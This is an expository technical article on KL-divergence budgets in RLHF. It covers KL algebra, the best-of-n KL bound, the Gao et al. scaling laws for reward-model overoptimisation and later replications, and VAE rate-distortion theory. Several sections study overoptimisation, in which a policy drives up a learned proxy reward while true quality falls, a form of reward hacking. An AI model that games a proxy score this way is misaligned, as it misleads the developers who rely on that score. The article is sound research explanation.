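# KL budgets in reward optimisation read as a rate–distortion trade-off

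## Background: optimising a learned reward while staying near a reference model

A KL budget limits how far a language model may move from its starting point while developers optimise it against a learned score. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers use these budgets in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of training methods that produced ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes much of the research on RLHF training as work on how to use a "KL budget", and reports that most implementations still include a KL term.

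The same KL term appears in the training objective of the variational autoencoder, a model that learns to compress data and reconstruct them. There it is treated as an information rate, which the designer trades against distortion, the reconstruction error. The KL term in reward optimisation can be read the same way, as a rate used to gain reward, but how much that reading explains is an open question.

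### Policies, reward models and what they stand in for

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives the probability of that response to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, a rule for choosing actions like this is called a policy, written π(y|x). RLHF usually treats the whole response as one action and gives it one score. The reference policy, π₀, is the model before reward optimisation, which developers have typically already fine-tuned on demonstrations of good answers.

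The score comes from a second network, the reward model. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is easier than writing a good answer from scratch. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) sets out the usual assumption that an annotator prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. A response whose reward is one unit higher than the other's has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-unit difference raises this to 88%. Training fits the rewards to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood. Because only differences enter the formula, adding a constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the average level of reward has no meaning by itself. The useful quantity is the gain, which is the mean reward under the optimised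 policy minus the mean reward under the reference policy.

The reward model outputs a proxy reward. The gold reward is the score that represents what people really want, and it is used only for evaluation. In an experiment, the gold reward may come from new human judgements or from a larger reward model that stands in for the humans, as in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

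The two scores diverge because a reward model has limited capacity and learns from a modest number of comparisons over a narrow range of responses. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested their reward models on deliberately bad summaries. In about four cases out of ten, their larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored a post's title written twice higher than the title written once. An error like that does little harm while the policy rarely produces doubled titles, but optimisation makes rare, overrated responses common.

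The same team tested this by training policies against an earlier version of the reward model, with varying amounts of optimisation, and asking labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' ratings fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference. Overoptimisation is the regime in which proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) applies the same test from one training step to the next. Lambert points out that overoptimisation differs from overfitting, where performance on the same task drops on new data. An overoptimised policy earns more proxy reward even on new prompts.

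### KL divergence, worked by hand

For one prompt, the KL divergence of a policy from the reference policy is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

with the sum running over all responses y. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. K denotes this quantity for whole responses, averaged over prompts.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Multiply these by 1, 2 and 4. The products are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, which add up to 2, and dividing by 2 gives a new policy with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Its divergence from the reference is

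K = ¼ log(½) + ¼ log(1) + ½ log(2) = −0.173 + 0 + 0.347 = 0.173 nats.

The sum is never negative, even though individual terms can be. If the proxy rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, the mean proxy reward rises from 0.75 to 1.25, a gain of 0.5.

Because KL measures the size of a change but not its direction, a different policy, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, also lies 0.173 nats from the reference. It moves the same amount of probability, but to B, so it gains only 0.25.

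OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* offers a way to picture larger KL values. Suppose a procedure samples from the reference policy until a response falls in a chosen subset, then returns that response. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is minus the logarithm of the subset's probability under that policy. One nat therefore corresponds to keeping 37% of what the reference policy would produce, and ten nats to keeping about one response in 22,000.

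Practitioners often say "KL distance", but KL divergence is not symmetric. A policy that always answers C has a divergence of log 4 = 1.39 nats from the reference, while the reference's divergence from that policy is infinite. RLHF penalises the new policy's divergence from the reference, so the penalty is high where the new policy puts weight on responses that are very unlikely under the reference.

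### Penalty and budget

Developers can control K in two ways. The penalty form, in the notation of Liu and colleagues, is

maximise (mean proxy reward) − τ × KL,

where τ, the KL coefficient, is the price of one nat in units of reward. The budget form is

maximise (mean proxy reward) subject to KL ≤ K.

The penalty form has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a compact derivation. Differentiate the penalised objective with respect to the probability of each response, with a Lagrange multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one. Setting the result to zero gives

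r(x,y) − τ (log [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + 1) + λ = 0,

so that π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ). This reweighting is exponential tilting. The factors 1, 2 and 4 in the example are exactly such weights, for rewards 0, 1 and 2 and τ = 1/log 2 ≈ 1.44. At that price the tilted policy scores 1.25 − 1.44 × 0.173 = 1.00 on the penalised objective. The reference policy scores 0.75, and the policy that always answers C scores 0, because its 1.39 nats cost as much as its reward of 2 is worth.

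Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, presents the two forms together and notes that the budget form has a solution of the same shape, with τ set so that the divergence equals the budget. Each budget thus has a matching τ, until the policy gives only top-scoring responses and a larger budget no longer increases the reward. The budget applies to the average over prompts, so the optimal policy diverges more from the reference on prompts where each nat of divergence gains more reward. As the budget grows, the best attainable proxy reward never falls, because every policy allowed under the smaller budget remains allowed. Wahi cautions that this holds for the true optimum and need not hold for each step of a practical search.

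Gold reward comes with no such guarantee. Give the three responses gold rewards of 0, 1 and 0.25, so that the reward model badly overrates C, and lower the price step by step:

| Policy | A | B | C | K (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Tilted, τ = 1.44 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1.25 | 0.38 |
| Tilted, τ = 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 1.64 | 0.36 |
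| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.39 | 2.00 | 0.25 |

Gold reward rises at first because the policy shifts probability away from A, the worst response. It then falls as probability moves from B to C, and ends below its starting value.

### Two optimisers: reinforcement learning and best-of-n

A real language model has too many possible responses to list and reweight, so reinforcement learning approaches the optimum by changing the model's weights. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty in the score, so each response received its proxy reward minus τ log [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the subtracted term equals τ times the KL divergence, so there is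 no need to sum over all possible responses. They included the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

Best-of-n sampling does not change the model's weights. It draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. The returned responses follow a new distribution, which has a KL divergence from the reference policy. A larger n means more optimisation but requires more computation for every answer.

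Stiennon and colleagues compared PPO and best-of-n outputs at equal average proxy reward. Labellers judged them to be of similar quality, but the PPO policy was farther from the starting model in KL. Gao and colleagues, who describe KL as "a resource to be spent", also found that reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

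### The KL divergence of best-of-n

For best-of-n, K follows from n alone under one assumption. Rank all responses to a prompt by proxy reward, and let u be the share of the reference policy's probability that lies at or below a given response. If no two responses tie and no single response carries appreciable probability, then u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a random draw. All n draws fall below a value u with probability uⁿ, so the largest of them has density n uⁿ⁻¹, where a single draw has density 1. The ratio of the best-of-n policy to the reference policy is therefore n uⁿ⁻¹, and

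K = E[log(n uⁿ⁻¹)] = log n + (n − 1) E[log u],

where the expectation is over the winning draw. For a uniform draw, −log u is an exponential variable with mean 1. The winning draw has the smallest of n such variables, and the mean of that smallest one is 1/n. Hence E[log u] = −1/n and

K = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to about 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. It grows slowly with n, reaching 10 nats only at about 60,000 samples per prompt.

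Stiennon and colleagues stated the formula in a footnote without proof, and later work, including that of Gao and colleagues, treated it as an equality. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed that it is only an upper bound for a model with finitely many possible responses. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, which gives a KL divergence of log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

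Mroueh's proof shows that the formula is an upper bound because passing two distributions through the same mapping can never increase the KL divergence between them. When individual responses have non-negligible probability, many values of u map to the same response, and some of the divergence is lost. The formula is exact when every response has its own reward and the distribution of rewards under the reference policy is continuous and strictly increasing. Mroueh shows that the bound still holds under weaker conditions that allow different responses to share a reward. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) cites the formula as an inequality when comparing best-of-n with the tilted policy.

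If no response has probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overstates K by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 1,000, the error is guaranteed to be below 0.01 nats once δ is under about 5 × 10⁻⁹. A 100-token response has a probability below that threshold even if the model gives each token a probability of 0.8, since 0.8¹⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The formula is therefore usually safe for paragraphs of free text, but it can be badly wrong for yes-or-no answers or multiple-choice letters.

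The three-response example falls in the second group. Best-of-four returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.06, 0.25 and 0.68, so K is 0.56 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. Its mean proxy reward is 1.62, compared with 1.64 for the tilted policy at almost the same K. But K and proxy reward together do not determine gold reward, which is 0.42 for best-of-four and 0.36 for the tilted policy because best-of-four gives B more probability.

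### Two questions

Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to the square root of K under both optimisers, and they fitted their gold reward curves against d = √K instead of K. This relationship isn't obvious from the definitions, since K is an average of log-probability ratios and reward is a score learned from comparisons. Explaining it would require identifying which features of the reward, the reference policy or the optimiser produce the square-root growth, and when it should fail.

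The other, practical question is at what K, or at what penalty coefficient τ, a developer should stop. In the settings OpenAI had studied by the time of its post, including summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. That number is specific to particular reward models and tasks, and OpenAI warns in the post that "not all nats are equal". In an ordinary training run, a developer sees the proxy reward and K at every step but has to pay to measure gold reward.

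## Measured curves of reward against KL divergence

The best-known measurements of reward against KL come from a single set of experiments by Gao and colleagues. They fitted two formulas for gold reward as a function of d = √K, one for best-of-n and one for reinforcement learning (RL). Later papers call these formulas scaling laws for overoptimisation. The formulas were not derived from theory, so their value depends on how well they fit the data and on whether the same shapes appear with other models and training methods.

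### The synthetic experiment

In place of human judges, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT work. It scored pairs of responses sampled from the policy, and the higher-scoring response always counted as the preferred one. The team made 100,000 comparisons this way, held back 10% for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They left out two smaller proxies that did barely better than chance.

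The policies were GPT-3-series models fine-tuned on human demonstrations, with 1.2 billion parameters in most runs. The team shifted all scores so that the reference policy averaged zero and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation, so the curves show gold reward as a gain over the reference policy in standard deviations. For best-of-n, the team calculated K as log n − (n − 1)/n. The RL runs used PPO with no KL penalty, except in one experiment that varied the penalty.

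Each curve is an average over many prompts, and the gold score for a single prompt can change erratically as n grows. One prompt was a riddle about something that is full of holes but holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55.

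### Two formulas and their peaks

For best-of-n, the fitted form is

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it is

R = d(α − β log d),

where R is gold reward. The coefficients α and β take different values for each method and each reward model. Since d² = K, the best-of-n form can also be written α√K − βK, a gain that grows with the square root of K minus a loss proportional to K.

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n,

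α − 2βd = 0, so d* = α/(2β), K* = α²/(4β²) and R* = α²/(4β).

One figure caption in the paper labels α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that expression is the peak's position on the d axis, not its height. For reinforcement learning,

α − β − β log d = 0, so d* = exp(α/β − 1), K* = exp(2α/β − 2) and R* = βd*.

Each form has a single fixed shape when d and R are divided by their values at the peak, d* and R*. With x = d/d*, the best-of-n form becomes R/R* = 2x − x² and the RL form becomes R/R* = x(1 − log x). The table shows the share of the peak gold gain that remains at different values of K.

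| K as a multiple of K* | Best-of-n form | RL form |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

Both curves are flat near their peaks. Farther from the peak, overshooting K* loses more reward than undershooting it by the same factor. Best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times K* but keeps three quarters of its peak gain at a quarter of K*. The RL curve falls more slowly and returns to zero only at e² ≈ 7.4 times K*.

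Gao and colleagues plot the fitted coefficients against reward model size but do not tabulate them. For best-of-n, both coefficients change smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For RL, α hardly depends on proxy size, so they held it constant and let β account for the differences. In both cases β falls as the proxy grows, so optimisation against a larger proxy can go further before gold reward starts to fall.

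The coefficients are easy to calculate from any measured curve with a visible peak. For best-of-n, α = 2R*/d* and β = R*/d*². For RL, β = R*/d* and α = β(1 + log d*). Suppose best-of-n peaks at 4 nats with a gain of one standard deviation, and RL peaks at 100 nats with the same gain. Then α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, while α = 0.33 and β = 0.1 for RL. These coefficients aren't comparable between the two methods, because α is the slope at the origin in the best-of-n form but the predicted gain at one nat, where log d = 0, in the RL form.

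Because the RL peak depends exponentially on α/β, small changes in β move it a long way. If α/β = 3, the peak is at e⁴ ≈ 55 nats. Lowering β by 10% moves it to about 106 nats, whereas the same change in the best-of-n form raises K* by only 23%. A stopping point extrapolated from the early part of an RL run can therefore be off by a factor of two if the fitted β is off by 10%.

Policy size mattered less than reward model size. The team trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same K, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

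### How the forms were chosen and tested

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error on their own curves. For RL they would have preferred a formula with a finite slope at the origin, but the slope in d of the one they kept, α − β − β log d, grows without limit as d approaches zero. With α/β = 3, the predicted gain divided by d is 77% higher at 0.01 nats than at one nat. They say the formula probably fails near the origin, so it is a poor guide to very light optimisation.

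They tried two repairs. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) gives a slope of α at the origin, but the formula then extrapolated much worse to larger K. They also tried the power law d(α − βdᵞ), with an extra coefficient γ, and the best fits had small γ. Such a law is nearly the logarithmic form, because (dᵞ − 1)/γ approaches log d as γ approaches zero. With γ = 1, the power law is exactly the best-of-n form. The logarithmic and best-of-n laws therefore belong to one family and differ in how quickly the loss term grows with d.

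The strongest test of the formula used best-of-n. The team chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, before running an experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The earlier fit predicted the new gold scores well, but it extrapolated less far than the sample counts suggest, because multiplying n by 60 extended the d axis by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. For RL, they fitted the formula to the low-KL part of each curve and compared it with the rest. This test is weaker because they had chosen the formula after seeing whole curves.

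For best-of-n, proxy reward looks linear in d, but the points curve slightly downwards and a linear fit did not work well. Fitting the gold formulas to proxy scores gave much smaller values of β, and the fits systematically underestimated those scores at higher K. The roughly linear growth in d also begins only after an early bend. An explanation of the square root therefore has to account for a curve that is only approximately linear in d.

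### How much KL each optimiser spends

RL needs more KL than best-of-n both to raise gold reward and to reach its peak. Gao and colleagues relate this to how the two methods search. Best-of-n always selects from the reference policy's responses, so K grows only about as fast as log n. Each RL step starts from the previous step's policy, and without a KL penalty K grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. This makes d grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so a curve of RL reward against d looks much like a curve of reward against training time.

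Some changes to a policy raise K without affecting either reward, while a well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal with little KL. K is therefore a poor scale for comparing optimisers. RL and best-of-n look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, although RL at first needs a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, and it eventually peaks at a higher gold reward than best-of-n.

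Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward that the policy reached at a given K, as one would expect when the objective penalises divergence, but did not measurably improve gold reward at that K. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller K, so its effect on gold reward was like that of stopping early. At equal K, the penalised runs had a wider gap between proxy and gold reward, so the team turned the penalty off in its other experiments.

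Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far the policy moves from its own recent versions, which indirectly slows the growth of K even when the explicit penalty is zero. Their experiment therefore compares this limit alone with the limit plus a penalty, and doesn't show what happens without either.

The RL formula also gave them a prediction about repeated training, in which developers collect new comparisons and train a new reward model between rounds. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance d/k, that these distances add up, and that α and β stay the same. Total gold reward is then

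k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k),

an improvement of βd log k over a single round. Under these assumptions the position and the height of the peak are both multiplied by k, because every round can climb to a fresh peak of its own. That can't continue indefinitely, and the team expects the formula to break down once the rounds become too short.

### The square root in other training methods

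Gao and colleagues took the square-root axis from earlier work at Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and saw reward rise roughly linearly with √K during training. The pattern was clearest when every policy trained against the same 52-billion-parameter reward model. In that case the lines for different policy sizes were roughly parallel, so training a small policy, which takes less compute, might predict how much reward a large one would gain.

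Bai and colleagues used a KL coefficient τ of 0.001, and K usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. A reward difference of 0.1 corresponds to a preference probability of 52.5%. They suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary, and it is unlikely to have produced the straight lines. They explain the lines by arguing that most of training stays in a region of small changes to the policy. They also guessed that the line might be an upper bound on the reward attainable at each K.

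These lines show reward model scores, not gold reward. To look for overoptimisation, the team split its comparisons in half, trained separate reward models on each half, and optimised policies only against models from the first half. Scores from the two groups of models agreed early in training. Later the models from the second half gave lower scores, and the gap opened sooner with smaller reward models. Reward models trained on two halves of the same data can share errors, so the test may understate overoptimisation. In a separate comparison, human ratings improved during training but did not match the reward models' predictions.

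Direct alignment methods provide a different kind of test because they use no separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses a fixed set of comparisons to raise the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. It measures both changes against the reference policy, and a KL coefficient controls how far the policy tends to move. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They used three model sizes from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and seven KL coefficients. Instead of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

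Win rates rose and then fell as K increased, although the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. When the KL constraint was loose, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the training data. The 1-billion-parameter model moved farthest from its reference and deteriorated almost at once. This differs from Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly changes where the peak falls. But in direct alignment the policy also serves as an implicit reward model, so a smaller policy is also a weaker reward model.

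The RL formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in K. This supports using √K as the axis but is weaker evidence for the logarithm, because Rafailov and colleagues found that a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n form apart from a possible constant, fitted about as well. Their data therefore can't distinguish the two laws. Win rates also can't exceed 100%, so they compress large gains, unlike an unbounded gold score.

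### Replications on current models

Experiments from 2026 confirm that proxy reward outpaces gold reward, but are less consistent on whether gold reward falls. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used policies and proxies of 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 families. Their gold reward was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. It did not rise and then fall under best-of-n sampling with up to 256 samples, a KL divergence of about 4.5 nats.

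This null result is consistent with the best-of-n law, under which a peak beyond 4.5 nats would only require α/β to be above 4.3. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) tested best-of-n over a similar range on two Gemma models, with up to 405 samples, or about 5 nats. The scores from all of its proxies rose with the number of samples. Of the three proxies compared, the standard reward model gave its selected responses the highest proxy scores, but those responses received the lowest gold scores.

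Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, went much further, to 8,192 samples per prompt, or about 8 nats. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their fits describe how the highest gold reward in that range grows with the amount of preference data, not the shape of each curve in K. They obtained nearly the same fits when they replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, computed by reweighting the 8,192 responses to each prompt. They did not train policies, which they name as a next step.

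Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen and Llama policies with Qwen and Llama proxies, and these runs covered a very different range of K from their best-of-n tests. In a pilot run, K passed 4 nats before the first scheduled evaluation. After 600 steps, K was between 112 and 261 nats, depending on the pairing. By then, between 41% and 66% of the proxy gain had no matching gold gain. Gold reward had levelled off and was at most 0.1 standard deviations below its peak.

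OpenAI's earlier figure of about 10 nats, after which the true objective declines, clearly does not apply to these runs. K is summed over the whole response, and in one pairing the average response grew from 218 to 847 tokens, so length may explain part of the difference.

The plateau is weaker evidence against the RL law than it looks. With a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, gold reward rose by about 1.2 standard deviations and then fell by 0.03. The RL formula gives a drop of that size at about 1.5 times K*, so runs that stopped there would look flat even if the law were right. Only longer runs could show whether reward would fall further.

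Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to their KL penalty (τ = 0.005). At 112 nats, it subtracts 0.56 standard deviations of proxy reward, far more than the penalty Bai and colleagues used. An exploratory run with τ = 0.001 ended 0.067 below its peak, while runs with τ = 0.01 and 0.05 ended at most 0.007 below. These differences fit the earlier finding that a penalty acts like early stopping, since a smaller penalty per nat lets the policy move farther along the curve. However, each setting had only one run, and comparing falls from the peak doesn't show whether gold reward was the same at equal K.

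Their RL and best-of-n results can be compared directly at 4 nats. The share of proxy gain without a matching gold gain was lower for RL in three of the four pairings. With a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, for example, it was 14% for RL and 24% for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that RL started with the larger gap, but they compared the methods at equal proxy reward rather than equal K, so both results can be right. The confidence intervals for RL are also wide.

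*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a clear rise and fall in gold ratings for creative writing. The team trained Qwen3 policies with an online version of DPO, in which a language model judges fresh pairs of stories at every step. A fixed 32-billion-parameter judge was the gold evaluator, and the team converted its choices into Elo ratings. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a judge of the same size peaked at a gold rating of 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge stood at 542. The team tracked ratings over training steps rather than d, so the fall supports overoptimisation in general but not a particular formula in d.

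Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy, which agrees with the older result on proxy size. A judge's accuracy predicted policy quality less reliably. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimisation equally well. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, judges that wrote out their reasoning before choosing were more accurate on a fixed test set than judges that gave only a verdict, but the verdict-only judges trained policies with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge also had different training objectives, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference.

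## How the variational autoencoder objective trades rate against distortion

The square-root formulas describe reward curves without explaining them. In rate–distortion theory, the branch of information theory that covers lossy compression, the shapes of the curves follow from stated assumptions. The KL term in a variational autoencoder (VAE) corresponds to a position on one of these curves, and developers weight it much as they weight the KL penalty in reward optimisation.

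### The ELBO as distortion plus rate

A VAE's encoder, q(z|x), turns a data point x, such as an image, into a random latent code z, usually a short list of numbers. Its decoder, p(x|z), turns a code into a probability distribution over data points. The prior, m(z), is a distribution over codes that doesn't depend on x. To generate a new image, a user draws a code from the prior and passes it to the decoder.

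The model's probability for x is the average of p(x|z) over all codes drawn from the prior, which is usually too expensive to compute. Training therefore maximises a lower bound on its logarithm. Multiplying and dividing by q(z|x) gives

log p(x) = log E[m(z) p(x|z) / q(z|x)] ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x)‖m(z)),

where the expectations are over codes drawn from the encoder. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

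Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, gave its two terms names from compression. Averaged over the data, they are

D = E[−log p(x|z)] and R = E[KL(q(z|x)‖m(z))], so that ELBO = −(D + R).

The distortion D is the reconstruction error, measured by how little probability the decoder gives to the original data point. The rate R is the number of extra nats needed to describe the encoder's codes with a codebook designed for the prior.

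### The sandwich bound

The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of nats that the code conveys about the data point on average. It is hard to compute directly, but Alemi and colleagues show that

H − D ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ R,

where H is the entropy of the data, a constant that the model can't change.

The upper bound comes from comparing the prior with q(z), the encoder's average output over all data points. Inserting q(z) into the logarithm splits the rate into two parts:

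R = E[log (q(z|x)/q(z))] + E[log (q(z)/m(z))] = I(X;Z) + KL(q(z)‖m(z)).

The rate is therefore the mutual information plus the mismatch between the encoder's average output and the prior. Similar algebra gives the lower bound. If q(x|z) is the exact distribution of data points given a code, then

D = H − I(X;Z) + E[KL(q(x|z)‖p(x|z))],

where the last term is the decoder's mismatch. When the two equations are added, the mutual information cancels, and D + R equals H plus the two mismatches. The ELBO thus depends on how well the prior and the decoder fit the encoder, but not on how much information the code carries.

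For example, a fair coin flip has entropy H = log 2 = 0.693 nats. If the encoder reports the result correctly 90% of the time, it conveys 0.368 nats. With an even prior over the two codes and a decoder that gives 90% probability to the reported side, the rate R is 0.368 and the distortion D is 0.325, which add up to H. Changing the prior to 80/20 raises only R, to 0.591, while using a decoder that gives the reported side 70% probability raises only D, to 0.441.

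### The rate–distortion plane

Alemi and colleagues plot each model as a point, with rate (R) on one axis and distortion (D) on the other. For discrete data, no model can lie below the line D + R = H, where H is the entropy of the data, even with an unlimited choice of encoders, decoders and priors.

At one end of the diagonal, R = 0 and D = H. Every data point produces the same distribution of codes, so the code carries no information, and the decoder has to model the data by itself. A powerful autoregressive decoder, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones, can come close to this. At the other end, R = H and D = 0, because the code identifies the data point exactly. All points on the diagonal have the same ELBO, −H, so a model that ignores its code can have the same ELBO as one that reconstructs its input perfectly.

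The encoder can reach every point in between by sending the whole data point with probability λ and an "erased" symbol otherwise. The code then carries λH nats and leaves (1 − λ)H nats of uncertainty, so each nat of rate removes exactly one nat of distortion. The trade-off is linear because distortion here is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true data point. Xu, Huang and You (2026) use this scheme in *A Constructive Theory of Closed-Form Rate-Distortion Functions* to prove a more general result.

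Practical models have limited encoders, decoders and priors, so the best rate–distortion pairs they can reach form a curve above the diagonal. A worse prior raises the rate at the same distortion, and a worse decoder raises the distortion at the same rate.

### The weight as a slope

The β-VAE minimises D + τR, where τ is an adjustable weight on the rate, called β in the VAE literature. An ordinary VAE has τ = 1. With R on the horizontal axis, models with equal values of D + τR lie on a straight line of slope −τ. Minimising the objective moves this line down until it just touches the curve. At that point the curve's slope is also −τ, so one more nat of rate would remove about τ nats of distortion.

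This method has a limit, which Girod, in *Rate Distortion Theory*, states as a requirement that the curve be convex. If the curve has a dent, the line touches it on either side and never inside, so no weight selects a point in the dent. A straight stretch causes a different problem. On the diagonal,

D + τR = H − (1 − τ)R.

With τ = 0.99, the objective falls as R grows, so the optimum is at R = H. With τ = 1.01, the optimum is at R = 0, and with τ = 1, all rates from 0 to H give the same value. A tiny change in τ can therefore move the optimum from one extreme to the other, and no value of τ makes an intermediate rate the unique optimum. Fixing the rate and minimising distortion can select an intermediate point.

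Alemi and colleagues trained 12 architectures on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with weights from 0.1 to 10. The table shows four runs of one architecture, which had a simple encoder, a powerful autoregressive decoder and a flexible learned prior.

| τ | Rate (nats) | Distortion (nats) | D + R | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Unrelated to the input |
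| 1.00 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | Usually the same digit, with different details |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128.4 | Same digit in the same style |
| 0.10 | 156 | 4.8 | 160.8 | Nearly pixel-perfect |

Between the first two rows, the model goes from ignoring its code to preserving the digit's identity, yet D + R changes by only 0.3 nats, a near-tie that the diagonal predicts.

At high rates the architecture is far from the diagonal. The best D + R in any run was 80.2 nats, and H can't be larger than that, so the mismatches at τ = 0.10 must add up to at least 80 nats. Alemi and colleagues suspect that the priors were too weak, and images generated from this model's prior were indeed very poor. Training also doesn't exactly reach the theoretical optimum. At a weight of 0.10, the model trained with τ = 0.15 has an objective of 20.1, slightly better than the 20.4 of the model trained with τ = 0.10.

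### Training towards a target rate

Alemi and colleagues built a toy problem with a known answer to see what the tie on the diagonal does. A hidden variable takes one of two values, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and each value has its own Gaussian distribution. They drew a number from the Gaussian for the hidden value and rounded it to one of 30 bins. They set the Gaussians so that the bin carried 0.5 nats of information about the hidden value. The VAE had 30 possible codes and received only the bins as input.

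Ordinary ELBO training reproduced the distribution of the data almost perfectly, but with a rate of only 0.0002 nats. Its codes formed a single cluster that mixed the two hidden values. The team then trained the same model to minimise

D + |R₀ − R|,

with a target rate R₀ of 0.5 nats. This model reached 0.4999 nats and fitted the data equally well. Its codes formed two clusters, with about 70% and 30% of the probability, which matched the hidden values. Dozens of random initialisations gave essentially the same results for both objectives.

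The team knew the right target rate because they had designed the problem, though they argue that a reasonable target is generally not hard to guess. The target can't fully explain why the model found the true clusters, because it fixes how much information the code carries but not which information. Any encoder that conveys 0.5 nats gets the same score if its prior and decoder match it, whatever the information is about. The restricted form of the encoder, or the training process, must have favoured the two clusters. K has a similar limitation, since it measures the size of a policy change but not its direction.

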